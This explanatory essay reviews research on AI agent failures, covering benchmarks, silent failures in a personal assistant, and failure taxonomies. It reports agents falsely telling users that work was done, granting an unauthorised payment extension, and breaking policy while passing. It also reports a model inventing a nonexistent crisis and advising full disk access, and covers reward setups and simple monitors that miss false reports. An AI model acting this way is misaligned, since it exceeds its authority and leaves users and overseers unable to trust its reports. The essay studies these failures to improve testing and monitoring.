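Microsoft released ThinkingBox in August 2026 to test agents on business tasks. It has 507 tasks at five fictional organisations, including a hotel chain, a car insurer and a bank's internal help desk. Each run starts from the same records, and a program compares the final records with the correct ones. Microsoft tested 12 models with 20 attempts per task. The average pass rate ranged from 4.66% for Mistral-Large-3 to 65.36% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 passed all 20 attempts on only 128 of the 507 tasks.

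*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the benchmark, adds results for newer models. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra passed 58.3%, so the tasks remain difficult.

Microsoft sorted the failed runs into four categories and averaged the shares across models.

| What went wrong | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| The agent didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search | 77.5% |
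| A call that changes data succeeded, but the change was wrong | 12.1% |
| The agent's reply was incomplete, contradictory or premature | 7.9% |
| The agent never attempted the required change | 2.5% |

In the 12.1%, the tools accepted the agent's change, so only the end state reveals the mistake. In one run, a customer of the car insurer asked for more time to pay. The agent looked up her history, which showed she had already had two extensions, the maximum for her type of account. It granted a third and told her that her account now showed three. The closing message was accurate, but the agent had no authority to grant the extension. The true share of runs with a wrong change is probably higher than 12.1%, because the sorting rules put any run that also has an unresolved tool problem in the tool category.

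In one of the tool failures, a bank employee with read-only access to an internal application asked for permission to make changes. The agent requested the new access level without first removing the old permission, as it should have, and the tool returned an error because the employee already had some access. The agent falsely told the employee that it had updated his access, and it never created the required support ticket. His permissions were unchanged.

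Li and colleagues also calculated how many failures would get past simpler checks. Of 79,853 failed runs, 81% ended normally after at least one call to a tool that changes data. In 67% of all failed runs, the last tool reply also contained no explicit error, so a monitor that checked only for these signs of completion would approve them.

Neither percentage measures how often agents falsely report success, because an agent can end a run normally and admit that it failed. In 477 of the 507 tasks, the grade does not depend on what the agent tells the user, so an agent that makes the right change but describes it wrongly still passes.

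### Successes that broke the rules

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked at the passing runs, which Advani left out. They call a passing run a corrupt success if the agent broke a rule or misinformed the customer along the way, as when the hotel agent pays the correct refund without checking who is asking. A false success requires a failing grade, so no run can be both.

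They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, with four attempts per task. GPT-5 then judged each run on six points:

- whether the agent followed the company's policy
- whether it described that policy correctly
- whether it had done what it said it had done
- whether it reported data accurately
- whether it respected the customer's wishes
- whether it answered the customer's questions

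| Model | Retail: passed | Retail: passed with no violation | Airline: passed | Airline: passed with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were therefore corrupt, depending on the model and setting. Mistral passed more retail tasks than Kimi but far fewer without a violation, so a company choosing between them by the ordinary score would have picked the agent that broke more rules.

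The range includes violations that differ greatly in severity. Misstating whether a fare is refundable disqualifies a run just as changing a reservation without authorisation does. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and propose weighting violations by risk.

Manual checks confirmed 94% to 95% of the 131 corrupt successes that GPT-5 had flagged in the airline tasks. This high precision doesn't necessarily contradict Advani's finding that LLM judges are unreliable, because the checks covered only flagged runs and don't show how many violations GPT-5 missed. GPT-5 also had a narrower job than Advani's judges, since it received the policy and the correct answer and had to point to the turn where a specific rule was broken. Breaking one general verdict into specific questions probably makes a judge more accurate, although the two experiments used different judges and different runs.

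Some of GPT-5's violations as an agent resemble false success. In these cases, GPT-5 promised to carry out an action after the customer confirmed it, but never called the tool. The benchmark is partly at fault, because the simulated customer sometimes ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed the action, leaving the agent no chance to act.

### When training rewards a false report

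When developers train tool-using agents with reinforcement learning, a program called a verifier usually sets the reward by checking the end state. If the verifier ignores the agent's report, the agent gets the same reward whether the report is true or false.

*EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about AI systems that build training tasks for other models, describes a task in which a model had to deliver audio clips by an authorised route and report the delivery status accurately. In two recorded attempts, the model tried to deliver the clips to a download tray without permission, and the tool rejected the call. The model apologised for the error in one attempt, but in the other it said it had delivered the clips. It later obtained permission and delivered them properly in both attempts. Both got the full reward because the verifier checked the final delivery but not the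 conversation.

The training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed and receive a reward of 1, while the other four receive 0, making the average 0.5. If a successful attempt contains a false claim, training reinforces that claim along with the useful steps. A failed attempt that admits the failure and one that lies about it both score 0.5 below the average, so training does not favor the admission.

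The audio example shows that the verifier checked only half of the stated task. The model was supposed to deliver the clips and report the status accurately, but the verifier did not check the report. The example does not show that training made a model less truthful. All the recorded attempts at that task got the full reward, so none scored above average, and comparing them gave the model almost nothing to learn from.

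ThinkingBox could have the same effect if developers use it for training. Li and colleagues used its outcome rewards to train Qwen3.8-27B, whose pass rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. When the grade depends only on the records, that reward can improve the agent's work without rewarding truthful reports of it.

Developers could separately check the agent's claims against the log of tool calls, and reward a false claim less than an honest failure. They would have to keep the reward for honest failure well below the reward for success, or the model could learn to give up on hard tasks.

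### Mistake or deception

A false report is a lie only if the agent had registered that the work had not been done and said otherwise to mislead the user. End states and transcripts can show that a report was false, but they rarely show why the agent made it.

Some cases look like ordinary mistakes. If a tool accepts a change to the wrong record and confirms it, the agent has little reason to doubt its report. The bank's agent had more warning, because the error message was in its context. Even so, the message said that the employee already had access, which a careless reader could take as confirmation that the work was done. In some HiL-Bench runs, agents recognised that an answer was wrong and submitted it anyway. This is harder to excuse as a mistake, though an agent that can't find a better answer may submit a bad one without meaning to deceive.

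A model's written reasoning helps only a little in explaining why it reported work it had not done. The Qwen model's argument that an action should have worked suggests that it didn't check, but a model's reasoning may leave out what actually led to its answer.

A more direct test would copy a run just before the closing message and ask the agent in the copy, with no customer to satisfy, whether the refund exists. If it regularly answered no there and yes to the customer, misreading would be unlikely to explain the false reports. Advani's and Microsoft's data include no such comparison, so they can't separate careless agents from deceptive ones. Clearer tool replies and a final check of the records should prevent many careless reports, but an agent that meant to mislead could see that the refund was missing and still claim to have paid it.

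## Eight weeks of silent failures in one personal assistant

A program usually grades each benchmark run as soon as it ends, but in everyday use a failure can continue until someone happens to notice it. *When Errors Become Narratives* follows one personal assistant that has been running since March 2026, and records what went wrong, who noticed and how long that took.

The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as finding new research papers and writing an evening digest, and sends the results to its user as chat messages. It can call models from eight providers. By June it had 4,286 unit tests, which check small parts of the code one at a time, and 827 governance checks, which compare the system with written rules. One rule is that every job on the official list must also be in the computer's schedule.

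One person develops and operates the system with Claude, Anthropic's model, as a coding partner. They documented 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June and traced the full chain of causes for each. They included only incidents that lasted for some time while the system's own indicators showed no problem.

### Five classes of mechanism

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the environment | 1 | A platform quirk stopped the watchdog, the program that monitors other jobs, and it stayed down for seven days. |
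| Wrong assumptions in the design | 4 | A program read a model's reply by line position. The model left out a line, every later field shifted by one, and users got messages with a separator as the title. |
| Errors lost or stripped of detail | 5 | The evening digest failed two days in a row with only "502: Bad Gateway" as the explanation. |
| Invented content | 4 | Error messages became a news analysis. |
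| Omitted steps and blind diagnostics | 8 | A finished, tested job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule. |

The classes overlap. A quirk of the environment stopped the watchdog, but the study discusses the watchdog's week of silence under omitted steps because nothing was monitoring it.

The digest failure did produce an alert. The digest failed because daytime jobs had used up a backup provider's free quota, which the provider reported in its reply. Three programs then handled that reply in turn, and each dropped part of it. The study counts the failure as silent because the alert gave the operator nothing to act on. It acknowledges that other people might classify two or three of the 22 incidents differently.

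### From a malformed character to a "platform crisis"

The study gives most weight to the incidents with invented content, which it calls "fail-plausible". In the clearest one, the assistant sent its user an analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The analysis came from a nightly job that looks for patterns in about 290 notes. The job calls a model to extract findings from the notes, then calls a model again to combine the findings into a digest.

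1. Text collected from the web contained a malformed character. The program that writes requests to the model crashed on it partway through, so the request was incomplete.
2. The software that forwards requests rejected this one with "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. The job logged the error, but it wrote the log message to the channel that the calling script reads for results. The script saved the error message as a finding.
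4. The store of findings filled up with these messages.
5. The second call prompted a model to find connections across fields and gave it the error messages as material. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
6. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

Kraishan's experiment found that agents usually react to an explicit error from a tool. Here the error text did reach the model, but the prompt presented it as findings, and the failed request that would have explained it was missing. The study suggests that trouble at a platform was the most likely story for a text full of error codes. This is plausible, but the operators didn't test it.

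The most effective repair was adding three characters, `>&2`, to the logging command. This sends log messages to a separate channel for diagnostics, so the script no longer treats them as findings. On its own, this repair would stop the false story but silently leave the affected notes out of the digest. The operators also removed malformed characters from the text and added a warning about polluted input to the prompt.

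According to the study, every component in this chain behaved as designed. But writing errors into the results is a defect in the logging function. A unit test of that function could still pass, because the message itself was correct. The defect matters only when another script reads the same channel.

### Other invented messages

In another incident, the assistant saved a system alert in the chat history as if it were one of its own replies. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question about the system's architecture. The model answered that it had received a follow-up task for the alert, and told the user to give a scheduling program full disk access. Weeks later, the operators found that missing disk access was causing a different fault, but the model had no evidence for this when it invented the advice.

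A third message was based on true information. The evening digest's prompt included the day's relevant papers as background, with no explanation of what the list was for. The model inferred that the user's own project must have been released and announced the release under an internal version number.

In the fourth incident, an ordinary script produced the false output, not a model. When a weekly review got no reply from its model, the script sent out leftover headings as the review and recorded that a model had written it. The messages looked normal enough to go unnoticed for weeks. This incident is hard to reconcile with the study's claim that this class of failure is unique to systems with language models, and it leaves three incidents to support the claim that models turn failures into stories.

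To prevent more of them, the operators removed alerts from the chat history, labelled the source of each text in the prompts, and gave every job that calls a model a shared set of instructions not to make things up. In the nightly job, the patterns those instructions targeted, such as long chains of supposed causes, appeared 53% to 92% less often. The drop shows that the model followed the instructions, but not how many of the remaining claims were true. The study rightly treats prompts as the last line of defence.

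### Who noticed, and after how long

A person discovered about 70% of the failures by looking at what the assistant had sent, typically remarking that a digest looked shallow or that yesterday's analysis hadn't arrived. Unit tests found almost none, partly because a fault caught before release doesn't count as a silent incident. The 70% is an estimate rather than an exact count, and this operator may be unusually attentive, according to the study.

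The operators now set aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as a user would, with no coding allowed. They also have a model review the previous day's messages. The model has found real problems, including an invented claim, but it once reported that a complete message had been cut off.

The study reports that incidents lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, although it also describes a nine-hour outage of the gateway, the program that carries all messages. Three alarms failed during that outage. One was a quiet-hours filter, which held back even the emergency channel.

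The 13-hour incident began when the agent finished a task and wrote "task complete" in HEARTBEAT.md, a file it was using for notes. The software around the agent treats any text in that file as a signal to start a status check. In a status check, the model answers with a fixed code word if nothing needs attention, and the gateway deletes the code word before sending the reply. As a result, every message the user sent during the incident got an empty reply.

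A failure could have lasted 60 days, even though the study's incidents span only 54, if it began before the first documented incident. If it ended by 2 June, it must have started by 3 April, when the assistant was already in use.

The failure may not have been silent for all 60 days. Backups to an external disk were failing with a permission error, and the operators spent weeks of that time testing and rejecting six explanations. The study describes the 60 days as a silence in one place and an investigation in another. The cause was a macOS privacy rule that stops scheduled programs from reading the disk. The same rule blocked the tools the operators were using to investigate, which returned nothing, and the operators' scripts recorded the empty results as normal.

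The 60 days are therefore how long it took to find the cause, and detection came sooner. This weakens the study's claim that silent failures take ten to a hundred times as long to detect as to repair, because much of the delay in its longest case came after detection.

### Faults between working parts

Wu's *When Your Governance System Starts Auditing Itself* describes an earlier failure in the same system. On 8 April 2026, a user reported that notifications about new papers had not arrived for three days. Three scheduled jobs lacked a short prefix that loads the system's settings, so they used a placeholder instead of the user's phone number. Every notification failed without an entry in the error logs, while all 692 unit tests were passing.

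The notification code worked and the scheduler started the jobs on time, but the scheduler didn't pass the code its settings. A unit test typically supplies those settings itself, so it can't reveal that the scheduler omits them.

Testing every such connection is much harder than testing every part. Forty jobs with one test each need 40 tests, but they form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Most of those combinations never interact, and developers test the ones they think of. In a post from early April, Wu recalls that 393 tests passed while the assistant was telling users "I have no projects". Its system prompt was empty, and no test covered the step that should have filled it.

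Tests can also repeat the developer's mistake. In one incident from the study, 12 tests passed because their sample inputs used a heading format that the real program never produces. In actual use, the assistant sent three message windows instead of four.

Wu distinguishes three depths of checking, which fit the lost notifications well. A shallow check confirms that the phone number is in the settings file, and it is the only one of the three that would have passed. A deeper check confirms that the scheduled job can read the number. The deepest confirms that a message arrived, and may need the user's help.

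### What the audits caught

Partway through the study, the operators reviewed the first 15 incidents. For each, they judged whether the audit they had beforehand could have caught the problem, and whether the checks they had added since would block the same kind of problem.

| Judgement | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The earlier audit would have caught it | 0 of 15 |
| The earlier audit would have given partial warning | 2 of 15 (13%) |
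| The new checks would block at least half of the problem | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| The earlier audit had no check for that kind of problem | 12 of 15 (80%) |

The zero is partly due to how it was defined, as it was for the unit tests. The 87% is a judgement by the people who wrote the checks, who already knew about the incidents. The 80% is the most informative figure because it explains why running the same audit more carefully would not have helped.

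Later incidents suggest that fixing a single instance of a mistake is not enough to prevent repeats. The operators fixed a script that was missing an import, a line that makes another piece of code available, but two days later an automated tool introduced the same mistake into eight other scripts. By the end of the study, the operators had written 23 general rules and turned 14 lessons into programs that scan all the code. The study records no repeat of any problem covered by a scan, which is some evidence that the scans work, though few of them can have been running for long.

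A check can also fail silently. For months, 67 checks, equal to about 8% of the final total, passed without testing anything because the audit program looked for their code in the wrong field, which was empty. The operators noticed when they broke a rule on purpose and the check still passed. They now test every new check this way, which takes little effort and would suit any system with automated monitoring.

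New safeguards also caused incidents. A program that keeps the schedule in line with the official job list caused three of them. The operators now try to retire an old mechanism before adding a new one.

### One system, described by its operators

The study covers one system on one operating system. Its two operators, one of them an AI model, classified the incidents, and nobody checked their classifications independently. Claude also helped write the incident reports and the paper. The study discloses all this and says that the 22 reports are public, so other researchers could redo the classification. The governance software is available separately as *openclaw-ontology-engine*, so other developers can run the same kinds of checks on their own systems.

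The headline figures make the missed detections look worse than they were. By Wu's count, the system had 692 tests and 36 governance checks in early April, so the early incidents did not get past thousands of tests. Wu's posts also differ from the study on the system's age. An April post mentions 12 months of operation, while the study dates continuous use from March 2026.

The 22 incidents can't give a failure rate, because the study doesn't report how many jobs ran correctly and the collection leaves out failures that nobody has noticed. Those unnoticed failures may well include the longest ones. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) identified 170 silent failures in 1,030 execution records from seven agent frameworks, or about one in six. Those records come from two security-focused datasets, so the proportion doesn't apply to a personal assistant, but the result shows that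 such failures are not limited to one developer's code.

### Diagnosing a fault from the execution record

Even if people notice most failures, a model might help find the cause. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) using telemetry, the automatic record of each step's timing, status, input and output. They ran five applications, each with three to five agents, on five inputs per application. For each input, they did one normal run and one run with each of ten injected faults, for a total of 275 records.

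The researchers removed all signs of the injection and gave the records to five models. Each model had to rank the possible faults, with "no fault" as an eleventh option, and name the component responsible. DeepSeek-v4-pro, the strongest, ranked the right fault first in 24.8% of the faulty runs, compared with about 9% for guessing. It identified the right component in 31% of the runs where one was responsible, and got both right in 22%. The table shows how often the right fault was among its top three answers.

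| Injected fault | Among the top three, out of 25 runs |
|---|---|
| Tool returns an error | 24 |
| Request to another agent times out | 23 |
| Slow tool | 11 |
| Task sent to the wrong agent | 10 |
| Slow reply from another agent | 7 |
| Corrupted tool output | 4 |
| Call sent to the wrong tool | 3 |
| Same call repeated | 2 |
| Safety check bypassed | 1 |
| Oversized response | 0 |

For the two faults with an explicit error, the model succeeded in 47 of 50 runs. For the other eight, it succeeded in 38 of 200, or 19%, which is below the 27% that three random guesses would achieve. It also recognised 22 of the 25 normal runs, so it was not reporting faults indiscriminately.

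The model rarely recognised repeated calls, even though the records included a count of identical calls. A simple rule would probably do better, but Zhang and colleagues left rule-based detectors for later work. They also gave the models no worked examples and didn't test the strongest models of late 2026, so better results are likely possible. When they ran DeepSeek-v4-pro again, 48% of its first choices changed, although its overall accuracy barely moved.

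Other faults can't be detected without knowing what should have happened. When Qwen3-14B also received the normal run of the same input, it listed oversized responses among its top three answers 55 percentage points more often, and slow tools 35 points more often. The comparison didn't help with bypassed safety checks. The researchers explain that the check also approves the request in the normal run. The two records may therefore not differ in any way that matters, and a reader would need the policy itself to tell whether the approval was right.

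The user who missed the paper notifications knew that messages about new papers should have arrived, even though that user could not have named the missing prefix. These models lacked that information. A developer can record part of it by listing when each message is due and sending an alarm if one doesn't arrive. The alarm needs to bypass the gateway, which may be what failed.

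## How these failures are named, and whether the names trail the tests

The operators of that assistant sorted their incidents into five classes they devised themselves. Most teams that study agent failures also devise their own classes, so the same failure can have a different name in every paper. One explanation is that engineers have learned to test for these failures faster than to name them.

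### A catalogue that starts from tests

Tekion, a software company, states this view most plainly in *The 9 Ways Agentic AI Systems Fail*, a catalogue of failures in its own internal systems. It writes that public discussion has moved towards the right question but "the vocabulary hasn't caught up".

Tekion lists a failure only if it has occurred in an internal project and any engineer can repeat a test for it. When Tekion reviewed bugs in one new product, it found six kinds of failure. Two of them, "wrong computation" and "intent misclassification", matched none of the nine entries on the list, and Tekion left them out because it had no repeatable test for them yet.

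That rule makes sense for a list that teams are meant to run as tests, but it means the catalogue can't show that names lag behind tests, because every name in it already comes with a test. The two omitted kinds suggest that names can come first, since Tekion had seen and named them before it could test for them. Other teams do test for similar problems. The Carnegie Mellon monitor recalculates an agent's sums, and the *Agent Planning Benchmark* counts misunderstood goals.

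The dates don't show a clear lag either. Avižienis and colleagues published a general vocabulary for system failures in 2004. Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, announced in April 2025, covers both existing agents and agents its red team only expected to see, so some of its names may predate any test. (A red team attacks its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses.) Some tests are fairly old too. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers gave models a faulty calculator.

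### More than sixty categories

These failures have many names. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agent benchmarks and failures and lists more than sixty categories of error from them. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (Liu, 2026) counts over 130 descriptions of failures in ten works. Liu also argues that all of them reduce to five types with a single cause. This is hard to accept, because the list includes attacks by outsiders, which Liu's definition of silent failure excludes.

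The schemes differ mainly in what they classify. Other researchers most often compare their own schemes with MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. It has 14 failure modes in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. Its creators derived them from runs of seven multi-agent frameworks. A MAST label is closest to a symptom, because it describes something the agents did, whether or not it mattered.

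Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST*, show why that qualification is needed. They applied MAST to 310 runs of an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems. Step repetition, one of MAST's failure modes, appeared in over 90% of the successful runs with the model Kimi-K2, since an engineer often has to query the same metric several times. They also try to separate fatal modes from ones that runs survive, but they list incorrect verification as both.

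In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) read 170 failed runs and labelled one step in each as the critical failure, meaning the first failure from which the agent never recovers. They assigned that step one of nine causes, such as an invalid tool call or a misinterpreted tool output. An older dataset had already marked the failure step in some of these runs. In one of them, the agents recovered from the failure marked in the older dataset by switching from a web browser to a file reader, and the run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file path. The two datasets mark different steps because they define the failure differently.

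Software engineers more often classify defects in the code. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) studies 385 faults from 40 open-source projects and lists 34 fault types, 12 symptoms and 12 root causes separately, so a developer who knows only the symptom can look up its likely causes. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) gives each failure four labels: who was responsible, what went wrong, at which stage, and which of the agent's abilities was involved. For example, the agent is responsible if a tool call fails because the agent invented a value, but not if the call fails because the service is down.

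Other schemes classify failures by their consequences. Microsoft's red team used failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers consider how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. Its taxonomy separates safety failures from security failures, according to Liu, so it is closest to a classification of harms. Microsoft revised the taxonomy in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), after a year of further red teaming.

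In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classify what happened between the agent and the people affected. From 695 public incidents they derived 12 modes, which describe what people could know, see, stop or undo. They list the OpenClaw inbox deletions under "intervention or handoff failure", because the user's messages telling the agent to stop didn't restore her control. That label is accurate, but it doesn't show that the agent had probably lost an instruction beforehand.

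### One event under eleven schemes

The revenue task from the Carnegie Mellon experiment illustrates the differences. A tool returned half a table, and the agent reported a total of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

The table includes two more schemes. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) groups the failures in a trajectory by whether they appear in the agent's reasoning, the control of its steps, or its actions. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), a study of agents that analyse data, uses the term "blind compliance" for accepting corrupted tool output without checking it. Only the Carnegie Mellon team labelled this run itself. The other labels come from applying each scheme's definitions to the run, and some are debatable.

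| Scheme | What it classifies | Likely label for the $32,000 report |
|---|---|---|
| Avižienis and colleagues | Failures of service, partly by whether a warning came | Unsignaled failure |
| MAST | Behaviour in a run (symptom) | Task verification failure |
| Microsoft (2025) | Effect on safety or security (harm) | Safety failure, since nobody attacked the system |
| AgentRx | The critical step and its cause | Misinterpretation of tool output |
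| Shah and colleagues | Defect in the software (cause), with a separate symptom | Input interpretation, or failure handling |
| Li and colleagues | Responsibility, mechanism, stage and ability | Mixed responsibility, during execution |
| Wang and colleagues | What people could know, see, stop or undo | Failure goes undetected |
| *Diagnosing with Insights* | Where the failure appears in the run | Reasoning failure from insufficient context |
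| *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* | Use of faulty data, and the outcome | Silent ingestion, then fabrication |
| *When Tools Silently Lie* | Whether the agent checked the data | Blind compliance |
| Tekion | Failures with a repeatable test | No clear entry |

Most of these labels can apply to the same run. For example, the user may have had no way of knowing about the error, the agent may not have checked the table, and the software may have had no safeguard against missing rows. One scheme's labels therefore cannot be mapped one-to-one onto another's.

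The labels imply different causes, and therefore different repairs. "Misinterpretation of tool output" suggests a fault in the agent's judgement, so the obvious remedy is to train it to doubt what it reads. "Insufficient context" suggests that the agent needed more information, such as a row count. In a similar case, where the agent does not validate a malformed tool response, Li and colleagues' rule is to hold both the agent and the tool responsible. That seems the fairest description here, but only ten of their 1,196 failures from software projects received a mixed label.

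A scheme with one label per run also leaves out mistakes when a run contains more than one. Here the agent misread the table and invented the claim that its total covered all rows. AgentRx has a category for each mistake, but its rules allow only one category at the critical step.

### Whether the schemes are converging

Albayaydh and colleagues are more optimistic. They merged the sixty-odd categories into six clusters: tool-call errors, planning failures, decline over long tasks, poor coordination between agents, safety and security failures, and measurement problems. They argue that unrelated teams had already drawn overlapping distinctions, and that this is better evidence for a taxonomy than agreement within one team.

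The argument is sound in principle, and it works for tool calls, where two teams had independently listed much the same errors. Some of the other matches are loose. The review says MAST's three groups map closely onto two clusters, coordination and measurement. But MAST's verification group covers agents that fail to check their own work, while the measurement cluster covers benchmarks whose scores are misleading. The review also groups invented function names with calling functions the wrong number of times. These errors need different tests, because checking names against a list of valid functions would catch the first but not the second. Albayaydh and colleagues acknowledge that another team might draw the boundaries differently.

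Two attempts to translate other schemes into MAST gave very different results. When Barke and colleagues ran their automatic labeller on 1,022 MAST runs, only 7.6% received a label with no MAST counterpart. Li and colleagues found no counterpart for 63% of the failures they collected from software projects and 67% of those from research papers. A taxonomy tends to cover the kind of evidence it came from, which helps explain the gap. MAST's creators built their categories from runs like the ones Barke's team used, whereas Li's collection includes many service outages and installation problems that give little evidence of how agents behave.

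### What "silent" means

Teams may also mean different things by the same term. The table shows seven uses of "silent" and whether each would cover the $32,000 report.

| Source | What "silent" describes | Covers the $32,000 report? |
|---|---|---|
| *When Errors Become Narratives* | No error signal reaches a person in a usable form | Yes |
| *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* | The agent claims completion, but the end state disagrees | Yes, if a wrong answer counts as an end state |
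| Avižienis and colleagues | The system delivers nothing at all | No |
| Liu | The system goes wrong without an outside trigger | Probably not, since a tool fault set it off |
| Song and colleagues | A checker rejects a valid success | No |
| *"Tiny" Silent Hallucinations in Agentic AI* | The agent acts on a false belief that it never shows the user | Partly |
| Adeniji and colleagues | The agent corrects a wrong tool result without comment | No |

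Avižienis and colleagues' usage is the oldest and clearest of these. They call a failure signaled when the system warns the user that its service is wrong. The $32,000 report came without a warning, so it is an unsignaled failure. The personal assistant's paper notifications never arrived, a failure that was both unsignaled and silent in the 2004 sense.

"Unsignaled" would therefore be a better word for most of the failures that agent researchers call silent, but it is unlikely to catch on because "silent failure" is already common and most readers can guess roughly what it means.

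The usage in robotics is close to the opposite. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the programs that check whether a simulated robot has completed its task. In one task, the robot picks up two bottles, one with each arm, as instructed, but the checker marks the run as failed because the bottles aren't at the centre of the table, which the instruction never required. The paper calls this a silent failure. A phantom success is the reverse, as when the checker credits the robot with shaking a bottle that it only lifted. The paper reports 21 silent failures and 40 phantom successes among the checkers for 142 tasks. A phantom success resembles an agent's false success, except that the false claim comes from the checker.

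*"Tiny" Silent Hallucinations in Agentic AI* applies the word to beliefs. The agent in the revenue task had such a belief, that its table was complete, but it also gave the user the resulting false total.

Adeniji and colleagues use "silent" for a behavior that usually helps the user, which they call a silent tool-output override. In one of their runs, a faulty calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. The model continued with 6, without repeating the calculation, and reached the right answer. It didn't mention the error, so the user would not learn that the calculator was broken.

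### How well labellers agree

A label is useful for counting only if two people who read the same run tend to choose the same one. Raw agreement can be misleading. If two people each mark 90% of runs as successes at random, they will agree on 82% of runs by chance. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the share of cases where the two labellers agree, and *pₑ* is the share where they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two people in the example agreed on 91% of runs, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

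The Carnegie Mellon team had two models label the same 216 runs by behaviour and by outcome. The models agreed on the category of behaviour, such as a retry loop, drifting from the task or fabrication, in 67% of runs (kappa 0.58). They agreed on the outcome (correct, fabricated or honest failure) in 94% (kappa 0.91). Outcomes are easier to label partly because the judge can compare the answer with the correct one. A run can also contain several behaviours, and a judge that has to choose one may reasonably pick either a loop or the fabrication that followed it. Both judges were Claude models and may make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove that the labels were right.

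Kraishan found a similar difference when labelling how agents reacted to a tool result. The first scheme had three labels: no reaction, acknowledging a problem, and noticing a problem but explaining it away. Kraishan and a judge model disagreed in 32 of 92 trials (kappa 0.47). In 19 of those, Kraishan chose "acknowledging" and the model chose "explaining away". Merging these two labels left 13 disagreements and raised kappa to 0.69.

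The merged label is more reliable but less informative. An agent that warns the user about missing rows now gets the same label as one that notices them but dismisses the problem. The difference matters a great deal to the user, but the labellers could not consistently tell the two cases apart.

Several other studies show that people can label causes and behaviours reliably in some conditions. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) is about agents that operate a computer through its screen, and *Coherence Collapse* (2026) is about coding agents.

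| Source | What the labellers judged | Labellers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* | Outcome | Two models | 0.91 |
| *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* | Behaviour | Two models | 0.58 |
| Kraishan | Reaction, two labels | A person and a model | 0.69 |
| Kraishan | Reaction, three labels | A person and a model | 0.47 |
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | Whether the agent completed the task | People | 0.77–0.88 |
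| Barke and colleagues | Cause at the critical step | Three people, in pairs | 0.89 |
| Wang and colleagues | Human-agent failure modes | Two people | 0.74–0.93 |
| Li and colleagues | Responsibility, type, stage and ability | Two people | 0.61–0.79 |
| *Coherence Collapse* | Coding failures, from coarse to fine categories | A person and an automatic rule | 0.80, 0.71, 0.68 |
| Adeniji and colleagues | Whether the agent re-checked a result | Automatic rule and human review | 0.29 |

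The three agreement figures from *Coherence Collapse* fall as the categories get finer, as Kraishan's do. But the difference between agreement on outcomes and agreement on causes is less clear than the Carnegie Mellon result suggests. Barke's annotators agreed on causes about as well as people in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* agreed on whether a task was finished, and better than those people did for one of the three agents. MAST's creators report a kappa of 0.88, according to Albayaydh and colleagues.

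High agreement usually follows much work on the definitions. Li's annotators began with agreement scores of about 0.3 to 0.4 and improved after the team rewrote its rules for borderline cases. Shah's annotators scored only 0.32 when they first decided which software projects counted as agentic, and 0.83 after discussing their disagreements. *Harness-Bench* (2026) required annotators to support each label with at least two specific observations from the run. Two people then chose exactly the same set of error labels in 97% of cases.

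These figures show that people can learn to apply one codebook consistently, but not that teams with different codebooks would agree. The nearest evidence comes from a check by Li and colleagues on 50 of their failures. Their general mapping between the schemes implied that 33 had no place in MAST, while a direct reading of each case found 39. The two methods agreed on 36 of the 50. These counts give a kappa of about 0.32, so it is hard to judge consistently even whether MAST has a label for a failure.

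### Why tests can advance without shared names

A test of the revenue task needs a table, a tool that returns half of it, and the correct total. A team can see that $32,000 is wrong without deciding whether to call the failure silent ingestion, blind compliance or something else. This is the main reason testing has progressed while the names remain unsettled.

Developers also mostly test their own systems, so failure names specific to each system may serve them better than shared ones. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) argues that these names should come from the system's own runs, since a general list cannot anticipate its tools or its subject. Its method generates such a list automatically. On one set of annotated runs, the generated categories recovered experts' labels better than those the dataset's creators had written by hand. The method keeps the list's broad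 dimensions fixed so that developers can still compare systems.

Names start to matter when a test measures behaviour as well as the final answer, because the program or judge scoring the behaviour needs a definition of it. Suppose an agent receives half the revenue table, suspects a problem, and counts the rows with a different tool. It finds the missing rows and reports $48,750 without mentioning the problem or how it found the rows.

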